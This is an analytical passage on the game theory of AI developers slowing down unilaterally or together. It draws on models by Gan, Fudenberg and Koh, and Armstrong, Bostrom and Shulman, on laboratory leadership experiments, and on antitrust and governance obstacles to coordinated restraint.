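In the standard game, a leader with enough followers can profit even if they respond weakly. When rivals can overtake the leader, adding more of them never lowers the matching rate the leader needs to profit below r / (q + r), because each additional rival could also get ahead.

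This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers, and a developer might lose its lead all at once instead of unit by unit.

The loss also depends on which practice the developer adopts. Giving outside evaluators access hardly slows a developer down, so a rival that refuses to do the same gains little advantage. For that practice, r is probably close to zero, and the ordinary public goods game is a fair comparison. Training models more slowly gives rivals time to catch up, so r could be large for that practice.

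A developer that is far ahead risks less by pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states racing toward superintelligence, contrasts a frontrunner that can pause from a position of strength with a laggard that is tempted to cut corners. But a six-month lead doesn't necessarily allow a six-month pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between countries, distinguishes two measures of a lead: how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. The second can be shorter, because the follower may have more computing power than the leader had at that stage and can learn from what the leader did.

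### What happens when one developer slows down alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three developers that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A developer that devotes more builds AI that surpasses human experts sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three businesses. Using figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that a race at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

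| Research share of the developer that slows down | Each rival's response | Risk if only one slows down | Risk if a rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When a developer cuts its research share by 40 percentage points, each rival cuts by only 4, a matching rate of 0.1. The rate is only 0.3 even if the developer almost stops. In the last row, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent if the rivals hadn't responded, so most of the gain comes from the first developer's own restraint.

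The rivals in the model care only about their own payoffs, so it leaves out conditional cooperation. They slow down a little when one competitor has almost left the race, but they barely respond to a small slowdown, and they would speed up slightly if the prize were smaller. If real developers behaved this way, a six-week delay by one of them would probably not slow the others down.

Gan also shows why copying safety practices may not be enough. In the model, if all three developers raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because they would also race faster. Publishing every advance in capabilities immediately would work better there, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, developers would publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could use the results too.

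The numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. For example, if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### When the fastest developer sets the risk

In Gan's model, each developer adds to the total risk, so one developer's restraint always helps a little, as in a public goods game. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, the risk depends only on the most capable model, so one developer's restraint is wasted if another overtakes it. That is closer to a weak-link game, where one player's low effort can undo everyone else's.

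Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. There is no danger as long as both firms' models stay within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, either firm's progress can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, at least one of them would rather slow down even when the other keeps racing, so the race can't last. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint can be stable. Each firm would prefer that both hold back, but will race if it expects the other to. As in the weak-link game, the obstacle to restraint is mistrust rather than free riding.

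In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the first firm resumes racing and gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced all along. Their parameters imply that it would get about 0.370 if the rival also slowed down. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the rival is at least 17 percent likely to join in.

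That threshold is much lower than in the weak-link experiments, where each of three followers had to be at least 79 percent likely to match, because the firm in this example has only one rival to persuade and can go back to racing if the attempt fails. If four rivals all had to join and the payoffs stayed the same, each would need to be about 64 percent likely to do so. The parameters are invented, but the example suggests that a developer could use a short, reversible slowdown to find out whether others will follow without giving up much.

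### Can rivals see the first move, and does it tell them anything?

In the laboratory, followers see exactly what the leader gave. When an AI developer announces a delay, its rivals can't easily check what happens inside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

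Fudenberg and Koh show that if rivals learn about a firm's new models only when it releases them, the firm can secretly speed up and build a lead before anybody responds. When the risk is in the middle range, restraint can then break down if the delay before rivals find out is too long. Embedded evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten that delay.

In an older model, by contrast, knowing how capable the teams are can make disaster more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. One case has two teams that regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and a particular balance between skill and risk-taking. For that case, the paper's formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows how capable either of them is, and 67 percent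 if both know, because a team that discovers a close rival takes more risks.

The models give different results because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other. Openness about capabilities therefore helps if firms can still respond when a rival speeds up, but it may do harm near the end of the race. Evaluators could reduce this danger if they confirmed that a company had kept a promise but didn't reveal everything its models can do.

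Rivals can also learn from a first move that the danger is greater than they thought. In the experiment by Potters and colleagues, followers copied leaders who knew more about the value of the project. AI developers probably have less to learn from each other, since the leading ones build similar models and can run their own tests. But each also has unpublished evidence, and a delay that hurts its own business is a more convincing warning than an essay.

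Such a warning could influence even a selfish rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, restraint is possible only if their measure of risk is at least 0.5. The firms in the model know the risk, but a real rival might not. If a competitor's delay raised the rival's estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, restraint would become possible without any change in the rival's motives.

The warning is less convincing if the leader has something else to gain. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, Sacks wrote, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture," an attempt to get rules that favor them. Anthropic partly met this challenge with its later delay.

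### Few rivals, few rounds

Only a handful of American companies develop the most advanced models, about as many as there were players in a typical experiment. Having few players helps more in a race than in a public goods game, where extra followers can make leading more profitable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with the same assumptions as before and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent with two teams to 80 percent with five. If the teams mind losing to each other only half as much, two teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

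Chinese developers make the group larger and harder to influence. According to Berkowitz, Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them. An American developer might therefore refuse to follow Anthropic even if it trusted every other American company.

The condition that players interact repeatedly also holds only in part. Developers repeatedly make decisions about evaluators and safety tests, and can reward or punish each other over time. They start large training runs much less often. If they started one every six months, an 18-month race like Gan's would have only three rounds, fewer than the five that a leader needed, by the Erfurt estimates, to recover the cost of trying to repair a bad start.

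Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies have a reason to build trust if they expect to deal with each other for years, but that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once. They add that the race may never have a definite end, in which case developers would always have another round to consider.

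Leadership in AI is also voluntary, as when Anthropic chose to delay training. Voluntary leadership had mixed effects in the laboratory. If the most cautious company volunteers to lead, the remaining companies are on average less cautious. Arbak and Villeval suggested a similar effect among the followers in their Lyon experiment.

### Do companies like to match?

Many of the people who run AI companies say they want to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement on the pressure not to slow down alone, had 1,386 employee signatures by mid-September, up from 1,171. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

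The signatures are weak evidence of what the signers' companies will do, since signers give up little and don't commit their employers to anything. But each company can learn from them that influential people at the others share its concern. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and wants companies to start designing it before the government gets involved.

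How much that helps depends on the game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who each gain by defecting whatever the others do. Selfish companies in that position would race even if they all knew the others wanted to stop. If the risk is in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, though, a company that expects its rivals to hold back does best to hold back too. Statements that change expectations could then make a real difference, as one message to the whole group did in the experiment by Koukoumelis and colleagues.

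Some evidence suggests that people also match each other in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one moved them a step and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more right away, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

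Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make them less careful, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. If the effect is real, a leader that slows down and loses its lead may find it harder to stay cautious.

These findings are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether a higher maximum risk or a participant's dislike of risk would change behavior, and they found no significant effect of either. Both players chose at the same time, so the experiment had no leader, and unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them. The results still suggest that when players match each other's choices, unsafe choices can spread as well as safe ones.

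### Who could do the work of exclusion power?

Anthropic can't exclude a rival from AI development the way leaders in Jena could exclude a follower from the project. Someone else would have to penalize rivals that don't follow. In the standard game with q = 0.4, a follower gains 0.6 by keeping a token rather than contributing it. If the follower also gains the 0.27 that the leader loses in the earlier example, the penalty would have to be at least 0.87 to remove the incentive to keep the token.

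Governments have the most power to impose such a penalty. Askell and colleagues compare two American industries that tried to regulate themselves. The nuclear industry's scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care. They suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear program and can impose meaningful sanctions. The comparison may be too encouraging for AI, since many nuclear utilities had regional monopolies and didn't have to fear losing customers to a less careful competitor.

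The US government hasn't used this power to slow AI development. On September 29, Nvidia and five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. Gan reports that it calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and independent board committees, but contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

Customers could refuse to buy from careless developers, but they may also leave cautious ones. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startup customers were unsettled by the September promises to slow down. Askell and colleagues write that buyers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, and that much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it.

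Recruits are the group Amodei relies on most. Losing good engineers because it won't adopt a safety practice hurts a company. This pressure could work well for practices that demand little of a company, such as admitting evaluators. It's less likely to work for slower training, because a company that stays at the frontier can also attract people with the chance to work on the most advanced models.

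Investors could withhold money from a careless company, but they might also leave one that falls behind. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay, so investors don't always punish restraint, though this doesn't show that they would punish a rival for refusing to follow.

### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who agree to slow down may also conflict with antitrust law, which limits agreements that reduce competition. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which is bad for the companies but good for their customers. Antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition. Competition that leads companies to neglect safety can be bad for everyone, but an agreement to release new models more slowly could still look like an agreement to limit output.

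Gan notes that US Department of Justice guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Shared safety standards are therefore easier to defend than agreements on prices. Gan thinks the model supports treating limits on research speed differently from price-fixing, but the model doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Even the White House accord, which doesn't limit research speed, may raise antitrust concerns because its signers will meet regularly to set standards.

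A developer can slow down on its own without an agreement, so leading by example is legally safer than making a conditional offer. A promise to pause if two rivals do, for example, would protect the leader better but could look like an invitation to collude. The law may therefore encourage developers to lead in the way that protects them least if rivals don't follow.

### From students to firms

The best reason to expect similar behavior from firms is that they also have to decide whether to contribute to a shared benefit after seeing what someone else has contributed. The people who make these decisions may be as willing to reciprocate as anyone else. Developers also have a selfish reason to cooperate that the students in the experiments lacked, because a catastrophe could destroy their own businesses.

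Experiments also show cause and effect more clearly than studies of real organizations. Eisenkopf and Kölpin cite a pooled analysis in which leaders whose actions matched their words tended to have more trusting and cooperative employees. That fits the laboratory results, but good employees may also make it easier for a leader to keep promises. Unlike rival AI developers, employees are also not competing with their manager for the same market.

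The best reason to doubt that the experiments apply to AI developers is that the students in them can't drive each other out of the game, and nobody new can join their group. A chief executive who gives up a lead risks investors' money, may lose the job, and may see a new competitor take the company's place.

It is also easier in the laboratory to tell whether a follower has matched the leader. If a leader gives 10 tokens, everybody can see whether a follower has given 10. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may not agree on what counts as keeping a safety commitment. If a leader delayed training by six weeks, a rival could add two weeks of testing and say that it had followed, while the leader would think the rival had gained a month.
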